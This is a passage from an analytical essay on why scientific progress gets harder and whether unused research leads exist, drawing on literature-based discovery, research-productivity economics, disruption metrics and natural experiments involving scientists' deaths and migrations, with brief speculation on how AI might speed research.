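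Any specialist could have understood the argument, but a specialist in one subject had little reason to read about the other. Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, later looked more generally for two sets of papers that reveal something useful when combined, but that don't cite each other and aren't cited together by other papers.

*Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah, 1989) reports a trial of fish oil in 32 patients. Each took 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, and the researchers timed how long it took for cold to cut off the blood flow in a finger. Among patients taking fish oil, the median time rose from about 31 minutes to 47 after six weeks. Among patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease, 5 of the 11 taking fish oil no longer had attacks when the researchers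 tried to induce them, compared with 1 of the 9 taking olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's was caused by another disease did not benefit.

The groups were so small that, if fish oil did nothing, chance would still produce a split at least as favourable as five against one about 12% of the time. *Quantifying and filtering knowledge generated by literature based discovery* (Preiss and Stevenson, 2017) describes Swanson's link as verified, which seems too strong, though the trial does show that he had found a real lead.

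Swanson found others in the same way, including a link between magnesium deficiency and migraine. A few earlier papers had suggested it in passing, but most scientists ignored them. Michael Nielsen's book *Reinventing Discovery* says that trials later confirmed the link. *The promise of connected science* quotes this passage but asks why, if the literature contains so many unnoticed discoveries, other people haven't made a career of finding them.

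Swanson's successes may have been exceptional, which would mean there are few such leads. It is also possible that the search used to take a lot of patient reading, which few scientists had any reason to do outside their own subject. In that case, there would be many leads that a tireless reader could use.

### Papers and inventions that came before their time

Even a published finding can go unused. Merton compares such a finding to a signal lost in noise, which must be repeated before anyone hears it. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, but they had almost no influence until other botanists arrived at similar results in 1900.

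Researchers who study citations call a paper a "sleeping beauty" if it attracts little attention for many years and then suddenly becomes popular. In 2015, Qing Ke and colleagues looked for them among 22 million papers. They found no sharp line between sleeping beauties and other papers, because delays in recognition vary continuously from short to long. Many of the papers with the longest delays became important in a discipline other than their own. This fits Swanson's idea that knowledge gets stuck at the borders between fields.

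But some neglected papers become useful leads only after a later discovery. In 1958 two chemists published a convenient way to make graphite oxide. Citations to their paper soared only after physicists isolated graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, in 2004, because graphite oxide is a useful starting material for making graphene. Someone who fully understood the method in 1970 would have had much less reason to use it. Mendel's case is less clear. By 1900 biologists had watched chromosomes divide under the microscope, which made his laws easier to believe, but plant breeders could have repeated his experiments at any time.

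Inventions can also arrive long after they become possible. Weavers had passed the shuttle through the threads by hand for thousands of years before the English inventor John Kay patented the flying shuttle in 1733. With Kay's device, the weaver pulled a cord that knocked the shuttle across the loom between two wooden boxes. One person could now weave wide cloth that had previously taken two, and weave it faster. The device needed no new materials or science. Earlier weavers may have had less use for it if labour was cheap or they sold little wide cloth, and somebody may have built one that left no record. Still, a lack of evidence about the world can hardly explain a delay of many centuries.

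### How many unused leads there are

It seems fairly safe to say that unused leads exist, and that most of them are not ones everyone in a field would recognise as important, because competing researchers soon pursue those. A reader who could absorb every paper should therefore expect to find more unused leads between fields than within them.

Peng, Bonifield and Smalheiser (2017), in *Gaps within the Biomedical Literature*, give some idea of how quickly scientists use up the leads inside a field. In 20 biomedical fields, they looked for pairs of topics that should have appeared together in at least ten papers by chance but never had. They found 5,221 such gaps at the end of 2005. Scientists filled 31% of them within five years, and 48% of those where the same people were already writing about both topics in separate papers. The papers that filled gaps were 61% more likely than others to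 appear in the most prestigious journals. Some of the remaining gaps mean nothing, such as the one between assisted suicide and an enzyme called thymidine kinase. Others might be real opportunities, such as the one between liver tumours and neurons in research on how cells die, because liver cells and neurons share many biochemical pathways.

Preiss and Stevenson tried to list every link that the biomedical literature implied, within or between fields. Their software applied Swanson's method to papers published through 2005. Whenever one paper connected A to B and another connected B to C, it proposed a link between A and C, unless a paper had already made that link. This produced about 1.05 billion proposals. The list included 44% of the new links that papers reported over the next ten years, which suggests that much of what scientists were about to report was already implicit in published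 work.

However, those successes made up only 0.05% of the list, or one proposal in 2,000. Picking out a correct one takes about 11 bits of information, compared with 10 for picking the right hypothesis out of 1,024. The strictest filter that Preiss and Stevenson tried raised the success rate to about one in 600, but lost more than half of the correct links. When it merged only synonyms, the software made Swanson's own connection between Raynaud's syndrome and fish oil, but through the irrelevant terms "operating theatre" and "set of teeth". A much better reader would avoid such mistakes, but nobody knows how much further it could narrow the list without new experiments.

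We also can't tell from the list how many good leads it contains. A proposal that no one had published by 2015 might be false, might be too obvious to publish, or might be a treatment that nobody has thought of trying. A link that was published by then might still be trivial.

Another way to estimate the number of available leads is to measure how often projects duplicate each other, much as ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking some and seeing how many they catch again. In structural biology, 5% of projects had a rival. If researchers chose leads at random, that rate would imply about 20 available leads for every project under way. But researchers crowd onto promising leads, which makes the supply look smaller than it is, and avoid topics they know a rival is working on, which makes it look larger. The estimate also depends on the quality of the leads. If half the projects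 on the most important proteins had a rival, the same calculation would give fewer than one and a half leads per project.

Even a perfect reader would have to find out which of its leads were right. In medicine, each lead might need a trial like the one for fish oil, which took 17 weeks and was still too small to be conclusive.

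## Why each new idea takes more research than the last

If the supply of leads were shrinking, we would expect each discovery to take more research than the one before. Economists test for this by dividing the rate of progress by the research effort behind it, a ratio they call research productivity. It has fallen steeply in most cases they have measured. They disagree about why, and some of the possible reasons don't involve a shortage of leads.

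### Eighteen times the researchers for the same doubling

The best-known measurements come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* In each case, they divided the yearly percentage growth in something researchers were trying to improve, such as a crop's yield, by the number of researchers working on it. Records rarely give that number, so Bloom and colleagues estimated it by dividing research spending by the cost of a skilled worker. A company that spends $10 million a year on research when a skilled worker costs $100,000 counts as having 100 researchers, even if it spends half the money on equipment.

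A clear example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace in 2014 took more than 18 times as many researchers as in 1971. Similarly, research effort on corn and soybean seeds rose more than 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, but growth in yields did not speed up to match.

Research effort on new drugs rose about ninefold between 1970 and 2014, while the number of drugs approved each year less than doubled. Bloom and his co-authors also found that, for each published clinical trial on cancer, the years of life saved per 100,000 people fell from more than eight in 1985 to about one by 2006. But this ratio had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so ideas in a field can get easier to find before they get harder.

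"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measured progress across the US economy by total factor productivity, the part of output that labour and capital don't explain. Research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has fallen by almost half, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Böing and Hünermund (2020, cited on the blog Nintil) applied the same method to firms in China and Germany and found that research productivity had fallen there too.

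Progress has continued nonetheless. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate that hardware improvements have increased the computing power a dollar buys about 1.5-fold each year for six decades. *Where I have landed on ideas getting harder to find*, a post on the Progress Forum, points out that people also get better at finding ideas and put more effort into it, and that progress has sped up over the long run.

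Percentage growth may be the wrong yardstick, and Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions why anyone should treat it as the benchmark. A plant breeder who raises corn yields from 50 bushels an acre to 51 achieves 2% growth, while one who raises them from 150 to 151 achieves only 0.7%. Measured by percentage growth, the second breeder is a third as productive, even though both added one bushel an acre.

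The fishing-out parameter β shows whether each researcher's contribution is falling only in percentage terms or in absolute terms too. If we ignore duplication and the result grows steadily, β is the growth rate of research effort divided by the growth rate of the result. Between 1971 and 2014, research effort on chips doubled about four times while the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, so β is about 0.2. That is well below 1, which means each researcher was adding far more transistors than before. For the US economy, Bloom and his co-authors estimate a β of about 3.1, which means each researcher adds less even in absolute terms.

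The size of β depends on what is counted as progress, so comparing β values doesn't show that chip design has more leads left than the rest of the economy. If a computer's usefulness rose only with the square root of its transistor count, usefulness would have doubled half as often, and β for the same research would be 0.4.

### Whether ideas or growth became harder to find

The figure for the whole economy also depends on the assumption that ideas and output grow one for one. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026, first released in 2025) dispute this in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They linked patents to Census Bureau records of American firms from 1977 to 2021, which let them study separately how research leads to ideas and how ideas lead to growth.

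Fort and her co-authors found the same puzzle in their data. Research spending tripled, while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat. But patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose, and so did "breakthrough" patents per dollar, meaning those whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Older studies had found a decline partly because they looked at companies listed on the stock market, and Fort and her co-authors also see a decline among those companies. Studies of manufacturing alone would miss even more, since manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73% to 12%.

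They also estimated how many more patents a given firm produced when it increased its research budget. In the late 1970s, 10% more spending was associated with about 2.6% more patents, and by the 2010s with about 4.8% more. Patents also remained at least as useful to the firms that held them. Firms whose patent holdings grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this relationship was strongest in the most recent years. However, the growth that firms had in common regardless of their patents declined, especially after 2002.

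The main weakness is that patents measure ideas only roughly. Many ideas are never patented, and Fort and colleagues accept that these might matter more for growth and might be getting harder to find. Changes in the law can also make firms patent more without having more ideas. The steady link between patents and growth is some evidence that patents haven't simply become worse.

The argument also has a gap that seems more important to me than the quality of patents for judging whether discoveries still lead to further discoveries.

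A firm's patents can help that firm as much as ever while helping other firms less. Fort and her co-authors suggest that such weaker spillovers may explain part of the missing growth. If so, ideas are still plentiful but each leads to less progress elsewhere, which is close to what Bloom and his co-authors claimed.

Other explanations have nothing to do with research. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, the think tank where one of Fort's co-authors works, suggests three: ideas spread more slowly from leading firms to the rest, slower growth in the labour supply has lowered the rate at which people start new firms, and large companies use political connections to keep out competitors. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell. Whatever the cause, its effect is large. Lashkari and Pearce (2026),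 in *The Anatomy of the U.S. Manufacturing Productivity Slowdown*, report that growth in output per hour in American manufacturing fell from about 3.5% a year in 1987–2007 to almost nothing in 2010–2022.

If these explanations are right, a superintelligence might produce many new ideas without causing an economic boom. That would matter a great deal for the economy but much less for science. The challenge also doesn't affect the chip figures, because Moore's law counts the transistors on a chip whether or not the chip sells.

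### The dispute over disruptive papers

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become less disruptive, and many people took this as a sign that science was running out of ideas. The three researchers measured disruption with the CD index, which runs from −1 for work that builds on earlier work to +1 for work that makes earlier work obsolete, according to *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026).

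The score is an average over later papers that cite the discovery, the earlier work it cited, or both. A paper counts as +1 if it cites the discovery but none of that earlier work, −1 if it cites both, and 0 if it cites only the earlier work. If six papers cite only the discovery, two cite both and two cite only the earlier work, the score is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4.

Watson and Crick's paper on DNA scores 0.62. A 1965 paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Sham, which gave chemists a practical way to calculate how electrons behave in molecules and solids, scores −0.22. Both led to Nobel Prizes, so a low score doesn't mean a discovery is unimportant.

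Park and his co-authors analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Between 1945 and 2010, the average disruption score of papers fell by more than 90% in every broad field. The number of highly disruptive works hardly changed, however. Science Media Centre Spain (2023) stressed that the decline was only proportional, since disruptive papers made up a smaller share of a fast-growing total.

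In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) found that missing references distort the measure of disruptiveness. If a database lists no references for a paper, nobody can be recorded as citing the paper together with its references, so a single citation gives it the maximum score of +1. A plotting mistake had left these entries out of the original graphs, which hid how many there were. In a random sample, 93% of such papers and 98% of such patents did have references that the database had missed, according to *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*. These errors became rarer over time, so average disruptiveness appeared to fall. Holst and colleagues found that even random citations would reproduce the decline.

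Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* that a substantial decline remains when they use their critics' preferred data and leave out the entries without references. So the original figures probably overstated the decline, but the critics haven't shown that all of it is an error.

The patent results have a separate problem, because the study covered patents from 1976 onwards and ignored references to earlier ones. As heise's *Measurement error* explains, a patent from the early 1980s would look disruptive because most of its predecessors were missing. *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023), from a group led by Jeffrey Macher of Georgetown University, corrects for this and finds that the number of highly disruptive patents has risen since 1980, particularly in information technology.

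Even a real decline in disruptiveness would be weak evidence about the supply of leads. Scientists now cite more papers in each article, so they are more likely to cite a discovery's predecessors along with it, which lowers its disruptiveness score. The number of disruptive papers has stayed constant while the number of scientists has grown, but this is another case of falling research productivity, which still needs an explanation.

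### Searching for a better idea

Samuel Kortum offered one explanation in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997). In his model, doing research is like drawing ideas at random from an urn. Ideas vary in quality, and a draw counts as progress only if it beats the best idea so far. The first draw always does. After 99 draws, the next has a one-in-a-hundred chance of being the best yet, and after 999 draws, one in a thousand. Progress gets harder because the standard keeps rising, even though the supply of ideas in the urn doesn't shrink.

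How much harder it gets to find a better idea depends on how rare very good ideas are. Suppose the quality of ideas follows a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2, so that ideas at least twice as good are a quarter as common. The quality of the best idea found then grows with the square root of the number of ideas tried, so making it 10% better takes 21% more tries in total (1.1² = 1.21).

If researchers have already made 100 draws, the cost of each further 10% improvement rises like this:

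| Improvement | Quality of best idea | Total draws | New draws needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 100 | |
| First | 1.10 | 121 | 21 |
| Second | 1.21 | 146 | 25 |
| Third | 1.33 | 177 | 31 |
| Tenth | 2.59 | 673 | 117 |

Research productivity has fallen by more than 80% by the tenth improvement, even though there is no limit to how good an idea in this urn can be and researchers haven't used up any meaningful part of it. In this model, the exponent of the distribution equals β. With the economy's estimated β of 3.1, a 10% improvement would take 34% more draws. With the β of 0.2 for chips, it would take only 2% more.

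A more intelligent researcher could help by recognising bad ideas without trying them. If nine draws in ten are bad ideas that the researcher can skip, the same number of experiments covers ten times as many draws. This eventually makes the best idea √10, or about 3.2, times as good as it would otherwise have been.

Better judgement about which experiments to run speeds up progress most in the first few years. Suppose a laboratory has made 1,000 draws and makes another 100 a year, which improves its best idea by about 5% a year. If it learns to skip the duds, its 100 experiments become worth 1,000 draws, and its best idea improves by 41% in the first year, 22% in the second and 15% in the third. By the tenth year, the improvement is back to 5%. The laboratory keeps a large advantage, but its growth can't stay high unless its judgement goes on improving or the number of experiments keeps rising.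 Growth models can be used to estimate whether AI researchers could multiply fast enough to keep growth high.

The result also depends on how quickly good ideas become rare. If this happens much faster than in a Pareto distribution, each tenfold increase in draws might add only a fixed amount to the quality of the best idea. Some technologies also have a ceiling. For example, no solar panel can turn more than 100% of sunlight into electricity. Near a ceiling, good leads do run out, and greater intelligence would help mainly by finding a different technology.

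Kortum's urn model also leaves out the possibility that abler researchers draw from a better urn. Skipping duds gets them to the good ideas sooner, but ordinary researchers might never draw some of the ideas that abler ones do. Capturing that would require a different model.

### Combining old ideas

New ideas often come from combining existing ones. Martin Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, compared this to plant breeders crossing varieties to make new ones. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) recounts Weitzman's example of Thomas Edison, who thought of lighting homes with an electrical network by combining his light bulb with the existing system for distributing gas.

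If every pair of ideas is a possible lead, the number of leads grows much faster than the number of ideas. Ten ideas make 45 pairs, a hundred make 4,950 and a thousand make 499,500. Even if only one pair in a hundred is any good, a thousand ideas would supply almost 5,000 new ones, each of which can combine with all the others. Weitzman concluded that people's capacity to develop promising ideas may limit growth, since the ideas themselves would be abundant.

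Charles Jones (2023), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, combined Weitzman's approach with Kortum's. Researchers discover ingredients, and any set of ingredients makes a recipe of random quality. Each new ingredient doubles the number of possible recipes, so ten ingredients make 1,024 and twenty make more than a million. Very good recipes can be so much rarer than in a Pareto distribution that the best one improves only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of recipes. But that logarithm is proportional to the number of ingredients, so the best recipe improves by a similar amount with each new ingredient. Steady growth is therefore possible even when good ideas are extremely rare.

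Somebody still has to find the best recipe, and three hundred ingredients make more recipes than there are atoms in the observable universe. If quality follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, the best of a million recipes picked at random would score about 14, while the best of all the recipes would score about 208. A researcher who could tell which recipes were good without trying them would have a large advantage, which would grow with every new ingredient.

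Nobody knows how well a superintelligence could pick out good combinations without testing them. The software that Preiss and Stevenson ran on the biomedical literature generated combinations easily, but only one in 2,000 of its proposals appeared in a paper over the next ten years. If telling good combinations from bad ones requires an experiment each time, a superintelligence would have to run as many experiments as everyone else. But it could skip most of them if good combinations share features that it can learn from the ones already tried.

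Some combinations are also harder than others. Lee Fleming found in 2001 that inventions using unfamiliar components or combinations were less useful on average, but their usefulness varied more, so they included more failures and more breakthroughs. Bazzichi and his co-authors built a similar trade-off into their model of how AI might change research. In the model, companies choose how far apart the ideas they combine should be. Distant combinations succeed less often but are worth more when they do, and AI makes them easier relative to close ones.

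More AI leads to bolder research at first. But as AI takes over more research tasks, companies can come to prefer smaller, safer steps. A successful company profits only until a competitor replaces its product, and AI helps competitors too. A bold discovery also opens up more opportunities for them.

In the main simulation, research is boldest when AI does about 80% of the tasks. Beyond that, research becomes more cautious, but growth keeps rising because discoveries come more often. Under alternative assumptions of larger rewards for distant combinations and more competition, research is boldest at about 25% automation, while growth is fastest at about 70% automation and slows beyond that.

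Bazzichi and colleagues chose the numbers for illustration, so this result is a possibility and not a forecast. It also has little to do with intelligence or leads, since the AI in the model never gets worse at combining distant ideas and there are always more to combine. Growth slows because companies lose the incentive to pursue the best ones, so scientists who don't depend on monopoly profits might not slow down at all. In a model by the economist Joshua Gans, very capable AI can slow growth for nearly the opposite reason, by encouraging so much exploration that knowledge is spread too thinly.

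### The burden of knowledge

As knowledge accumulates, each generation of scientists has more to learn before reaching the frontier of a field. Benjamin Jones (2009) called this the burden of knowledge. Scientists can respond by studying for longer, which leaves less time for research, or by specializing more narrowly, which means they need colleagues who know the rest.

Jones found both responses among American inventors in the late twentieth century. The age at first patent was rising by more than half a year per decade. Inventors were becoming less likely to move between fields, and the average team was growing by about 17% per decade. Teams were also larger in fields where new patents built on a longer chain of earlier ones, as we would expect if people were teaming up because there was more to know. Cheaper travel and communication alone wouldn't explain that difference between fields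 so easily.

But more knowledge doesn't always mean more to learn. A good theory can replace a long list of separate facts. The best mathematicians of the seventeenth century took decades to work out the calculus that students now learn in a year or two. New fields can also start with little to read.

The burden is probably too small to explain the whole fall in research productivity. Starting three years later takes less than a tenth off a forty-year career. If teams had grown by 17% per decade since the 1930s, and larger teams achieved no more than small ones, output per person would have fallen to between a third and a quarter of its 1930s level. Together these effects account for far less than a fall by a factor of 41. Narrow training may also reduce productivity in ways these figures don't capture, such as by making people miss connections between fields.

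The burden comes from the limits of human minds, and AI may not share it. A company can train a model once on much of the published literature and then run as many copies as it has computers for, each with all the knowledge the model gained in training. The copies don't have to specialise for lack of time to read, and no knowledge is lost through retirement. This advantage comes more from memory and reading speed than from raw intelligence, so an AI no cleverer than a good scientist could have it, as long as it could use what it had read.

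Superintelligence wouldn't completely remove the burden. Much scientific knowledge is practical skill that never gets published, like the skill that went into preparing the calf DNA that Wilkins used. And as with skipping duds in Kortum's model, the gain would be large but wouldn't by itself stop later ideas from getting harder.

Some of the fall may have other causes. Fort and her co-authors describe work by Ekerdt and Wu (2024) showing that average productivity drops for a time when research expands and draws in less suited people. Copies of a good AI researcher wouldn't have this problem. Other economists suspect that spending on equipment hasn't kept up with the number of researchers. If they're right, better-equipped laboratories would help most and more intelligence would help least.

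Falling research productivity therefore doesn't by itself show that leads are running out. Productivity would fall in Kortum's model even with an unlimited supply of ideas, and it would fall under the burden of knowledge even if the next idea were no harder to find for someone who already knew the field. AI may help tell these explanations apart. If the burden of knowledge is important, well-read AI should help most in old fields where people train for many years and work in large teams. Those fields should remain difficult, however much the AI has read, if good leads are scarce.

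## What happens to science when talented people are gained or lost

If a shortage of talent holds a field back, the field should slow down when it loses some of its best people and speed up when it gains them. Comparing productive scientists with unproductive ones is a poor test of this. A biologist who publishes five times as much as a colleague may be more able, but may also have a bigger laboratory, better students or an earlier start on a good lead. Success brings grants, so small differences can grow over a career. When two excellent scientists work together, it's hard to tell whether they help each other or chose each other because they were already excellent.

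Economists therefore look for events, such as the collapse of the Soviet Union, that moved scientists for reasons unrelated to their research. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, point out that Soviet and American mathematicians had chosen their specialities without expecting to compete soon for the same jobs. When more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, some American fields gained many experts and others hardly any, and the difference had little to do with how promising the fields were. Economists can study the effects of political purges and sudden deaths in a similar way.

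### When a department loses people or buildings

From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists and political opponents from German universities. During the war, Allied bombs destroyed many university buildings. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, used these events to compare how losing people and losing buildings and equipment affected scientific output. A 10% loss of human capital (scientists and their skills) reduced output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the reduction persisted in the long run. A 10% loss of physical capital reduced it by only 0.05 standard deviations, and output later recovered.

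A standard deviation measures how widely output varies. If departments' output followed a bell curve, a fall of 0.2 standard deviations would take an average department from the 50th percentile to the 42nd, and a fall of 0.05 would take it to the 48th.

This is good evidence that people were harder to replace than buildings. A government with enough money can rebuild a laboratory, but a department that has lost its best people may struggle to attract others. The evidence about intelligence is weaker, because a dismissed physicist also took away knowledge, practical skills, contacts and leads. Science as a whole lost less than the German departments did, since many dismissed scientists continued their work abroad.

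Two of Waldinger's earlier studies help explain the losses. As Borjas and Doran summarise them, doctoral students suffered when their eminent professors left, but the colleagues who stayed were as productive as before. So the departments probably declined because they lost the work of the people who left and trained their successors less well. There is little sign that the remaining professors had depended on brilliant colleagues in their department for ideas.

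### When a star scientist dies

But colleagues in the same building may work on quite different problems. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008; final version 2010) looked instead at people who had written papers with a star. It identified 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while still active in research, at an average age of 57. They had 5,267 collaborators on the staff of American medical schools. The study matched nearly all of these collaborators with similar scientists whose own eminent co-author had not died.

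After a star scientist died, their collaborators' output (with papers in frequently cited journals counting for more) fell 5–8% relative to the comparison group. The drop became clear after three or four years, and output never recovered. Each star had about 47 collaborators, so the total loss equaled the output of two to four of them.

Azoulay and his co-authors tested several explanations:

- If the collaborators had mainly lost a partner in unfinished projects, the closest and most recent ones should have suffered most. Any extra loss they suffered was too small to distinguish from chance. On average, the last joint paper was already nine years old.
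- Grief should have faded with time, but the loss didn't.
- If the stars had mainly helped people get grants, collaborators should have lost more when the star had recently sat on a panel that awards them, or had co-authors who had. They didn't. Former students of the stars didn't lose more than other collaborators either.
- If the stars had been a source of ideas, people working on similar topics should have lost more than those working on distant ones, and they did. Collaborators of the most heavily cited stars also lost more.

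The last explanation therefore looks best, though Azoulay and colleagues caution that stars could have used their influence in ways the study didn't measure, such as persuading journal editors. The results also can't show what made the stars such good sources of ideas. It could have been intelligence, wide knowledge, or research taste, meaning skill at choosing questions and experiments and interpreting results.

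The study is also limited as a measure of scientific progress because it only follows people who knew the star. If their grants and journal pages went to equally good scientists elsewhere, science might have lost very little. According to MIT News, the economists suggested in the 2008 draft that another group might slowly expand to replace the one that shrank.

### Outsiders enter the star's field

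In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), the economists Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin followed the small fields in which 452 eminent life scientists had been working before they died. The title refers to the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new truth wins because its opponents eventually die. The economists identified each field using software that groups papers by subject, without considering who wrote or cited them. They compared these fields with similar ones whose eminent scientists were still alive.

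After the star's death, collaborators published less in the field, as the earlier study would suggest. But people who had never worked with the star published about 8% more. Many came from other fields and drew on a different scientific literature, and an unusually large share of their papers became highly cited.

These newcomers had apparently stayed away while the star was alive. The economists found little evidence that the stars had kept them out by controlling funding or journals. Most of the newcomers entered fields that had lost an especially accomplished scientist, which suggests that they had been reluctant to challenge a leader. Fewer entered fields where the star's close collaborators controlled grants or journals, or where research had settled on a narrow set of ideas.

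This suggests that these fields had leads their existing members weren't pursuing. Outsiders found them without having to be cleverer than the star. The fields lacked people willing to bring in ideas from elsewhere, much as the fields in Swanson's work on fish oil lacked anyone who read work from more than one of them.

However, the newcomers may have left equally good work undone in the fields they came from, so we can't conclude that science as a whole gained. The study also covers only the life sciences, where researchers form many small groups. Azoulay and colleagues advise against applying it to pure mathematics, where teams are very small, or to particle physics, where they are enormous.

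### Soviet mathematicians in America

The arrival of the Soviet mathematicians should have greatly boosted American mathematics. They brought methods that Americans like Persi Diaconis had needed for decades, and the share of Americans' citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled. The 336 who moved to the United States equaled about 1% of the 29,392 mathematicians already there. They published an average of 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, four times the American average.

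Borjas and Doran measured how closely each American's earlier choice of fields matched the Soviet Union's. The newcomers' share of American papers rose from almost nothing to about 12% in the fields where the Soviets had been relatively strongest, such as integral equations, but stayed below 4% in those where the Americans had been relatively strongest, such as statistics.

The Americans whose fields overlapped most with the newcomers' became less productive. Borjas and Doran estimate that an American with a perfect overlap (1 on their scale) published 2.2 fewer papers over 17 years than one with none, a loss of about a third of the average output. Hardly anyone overlapped that much, though. Americans who supervised doctoral students had an average overlap of 0.09, which implies a loss of only 0.2 papers, or about 3%.

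To estimate the effect on American mathematics as a whole, the economists projected from earlier careers how many papers the Americans would have published each year from 1992 to 1999:

| Group | Projected papers a year | Actual papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter of Americans with most overlap | 5,062 | 4,015 |
| Middle half | 3,519 | 3,607 |
| Quarter with least overlap | 901 | 1,253 |
| Soviet émigrés | – | 371 |
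| Total | 9,482 | 9,246 |

The Americans published about 600 fewer papers a year than projected, and the émigrés made up for more than half of the shortfall. The remaining difference is small enough to be due to chance. But the projection isn't very reliable. Americans who overlapped least with the émigrés published 39% more than projected, although the émigrés hardly affected them, so something else must also have changed.

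### A shortage of posts, attention or problems

One reason so many excellent mathematicians added so little is that universities created few new posts for them. American departments that train doctoral students employed 6,008 full-time mathematicians with doctorates in the 1990–91 academic year and only 6,147 in 1994–95. At the 82 leading departments, the number fell. Harvard's president and the chair of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle into American mathematics, and all of them refused.

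As a result, many of the newcomers took jobs that Americans would otherwise have had. Young Americans without permanent posts suffered most. Some moved to less productive universities, where they may have had to teach more, and others stopped publishing altogether.

Attention was also limited, because journals have limited space and leading mathematicians can read only so many papers. Borjas and Doran checked this by comparing countries. Mathematicians in Soviet-style fields lost more in countries that took in many émigrés, where they faced more competition for jobs. They also lost more in countries whose mathematicians shared journals with the rest of the world, even after accounting for the number of émigrés.

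These comparisons support the explanations based on posts and journals, but they can't rule out a shortage of good problems. An émigré who solved a problem in integral equations left one fewer for the Americans in that field. The émigrés continued to publish a great deal, which might suggest that problems weren't very scarce, but they may have been better at getting to the remaining ones first.

Borjas and Doran ruled out some other explanations. The losses remained after they accounted for each field's own ups and downs, so a general decline in Soviet-style fields after the Cold War can't explain them. The Americans also learned from the newcomers. Among the most exposed Americans, those who never wrote a paper with an émigré produced about a fifth fewer papers in the most cited 5%, while those who did produced about as many as before. Perhaps the benefits of working together offset the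 extra competition, but the émigrés may also have chosen the strongest Americans as partners.

This helps reconcile the American results with the results on losing people. A talented colleague is both a source of ideas and a competitor. When a star dies, collaborators lose that source of ideas, while outsiders take up some of the space the star leaves. When a star arrives and the number of posts stays the same, someone else often has to leave.

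The evidence that the émigrés added nothing overall is also weaker than it looks. In a second, long-run estimate covering 1992 to 2008, the Americans published only 149 fewer papers a year than expected, which could easily be chance. With the émigrés' 432 papers included, the total was 3.8% higher than expected, give or take about 4.3 percentage points. If we use the émigrés' papers to measure the research effort they added, effort rose by 5.7%. With a duplication parameter λ of 0.75, the simple formula for progress would predict a rise of 4.3%. The long-run estimate is consistent with that prediction, but also with no gain at all or a gain equal to everything the émigrés published.

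Counting papers may also hide some progress. If journals print roughly the same number of papers each year, better mathematics will mostly displace weaker mathematics and leave the count unchanged. Citations to American mathematics, including the émigrés' work, were about 4% higher than expected, but this too could be due to chance.

### Teenage talent and later discoveries

None of these studies measured ability directly. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, came closer by using scores from the International Mathematical Olympiad, where secondary-school students spend two days on six very hard problems. Students compete before they have laboratories, grants or a scientific reputation, so those advantages can't explain their scores. Agarwal and Gaule found that people who excelled as teenagers were especially likely to advance mathematics later. In *Finding Young Einsteins*,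 Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang found that success in other science Olympiads was also a powerful early sign of scientific talent.

A score still isn't a pure measure of raw intelligence, since contestants train for the Olympiad and some have much better coaches. A high score might also help a contestant by building confidence or making it easier to get into a better university. Agarwal and Gaule discuss this possibility in an appendix and acknowledge that they can't test it directly.

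The same data show how much talented people's output depends on their surroundings. Agarwal and Gaule found that contestants from low-income countries later published 34% fewer papers than contestants with the same scores from rich countries, and received 56% fewer citations, or about a third fewer per paper. Part of the gap arises because fewer contestants from poor countries become researchers. If scores measure ability equally well everywhere, a good deal of mathematical talent is going unused.

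*Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019), by Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues, linked patents to tax records and school test scores. Children from rich families were far more likely to become inventors, and differences in early mathematics scores explained only part of the gap. Children were also more likely to become inventors if they grew up in areas with many inventors, and they tended to invent in the same kinds of technology as the people around them. Those who grew up near makers of medical devices, for example, were especially likely to patent medical devices, which greater general ability wouldn't explain. Children probably learn from people in a field that the career exists and which problems are worth attention. But test scores miss some kinds of ability, so the study can't show exactly how much of the gap between rich and poor children comes from exposure to inventors.

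These two studies suggest that talent and opportunity are complements, and that the supply of talented researchers could grow considerably without anyone becoming more intelligent.

### Why a few scientists produce so much

A small minority of scientists publish most of the influential work. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka found that the number of authors with *n* papers is roughly proportional to 1/*n*². For every 100 people who publish one paper, about 25 publish two and one publishes ten. Output was similarly uneven among the American mathematicians Borjas and Doran studied. Among those who published between 1978 and 2008, the most common total was one paper, and the most common number of citations was zero. The most prolific published 801 papers.

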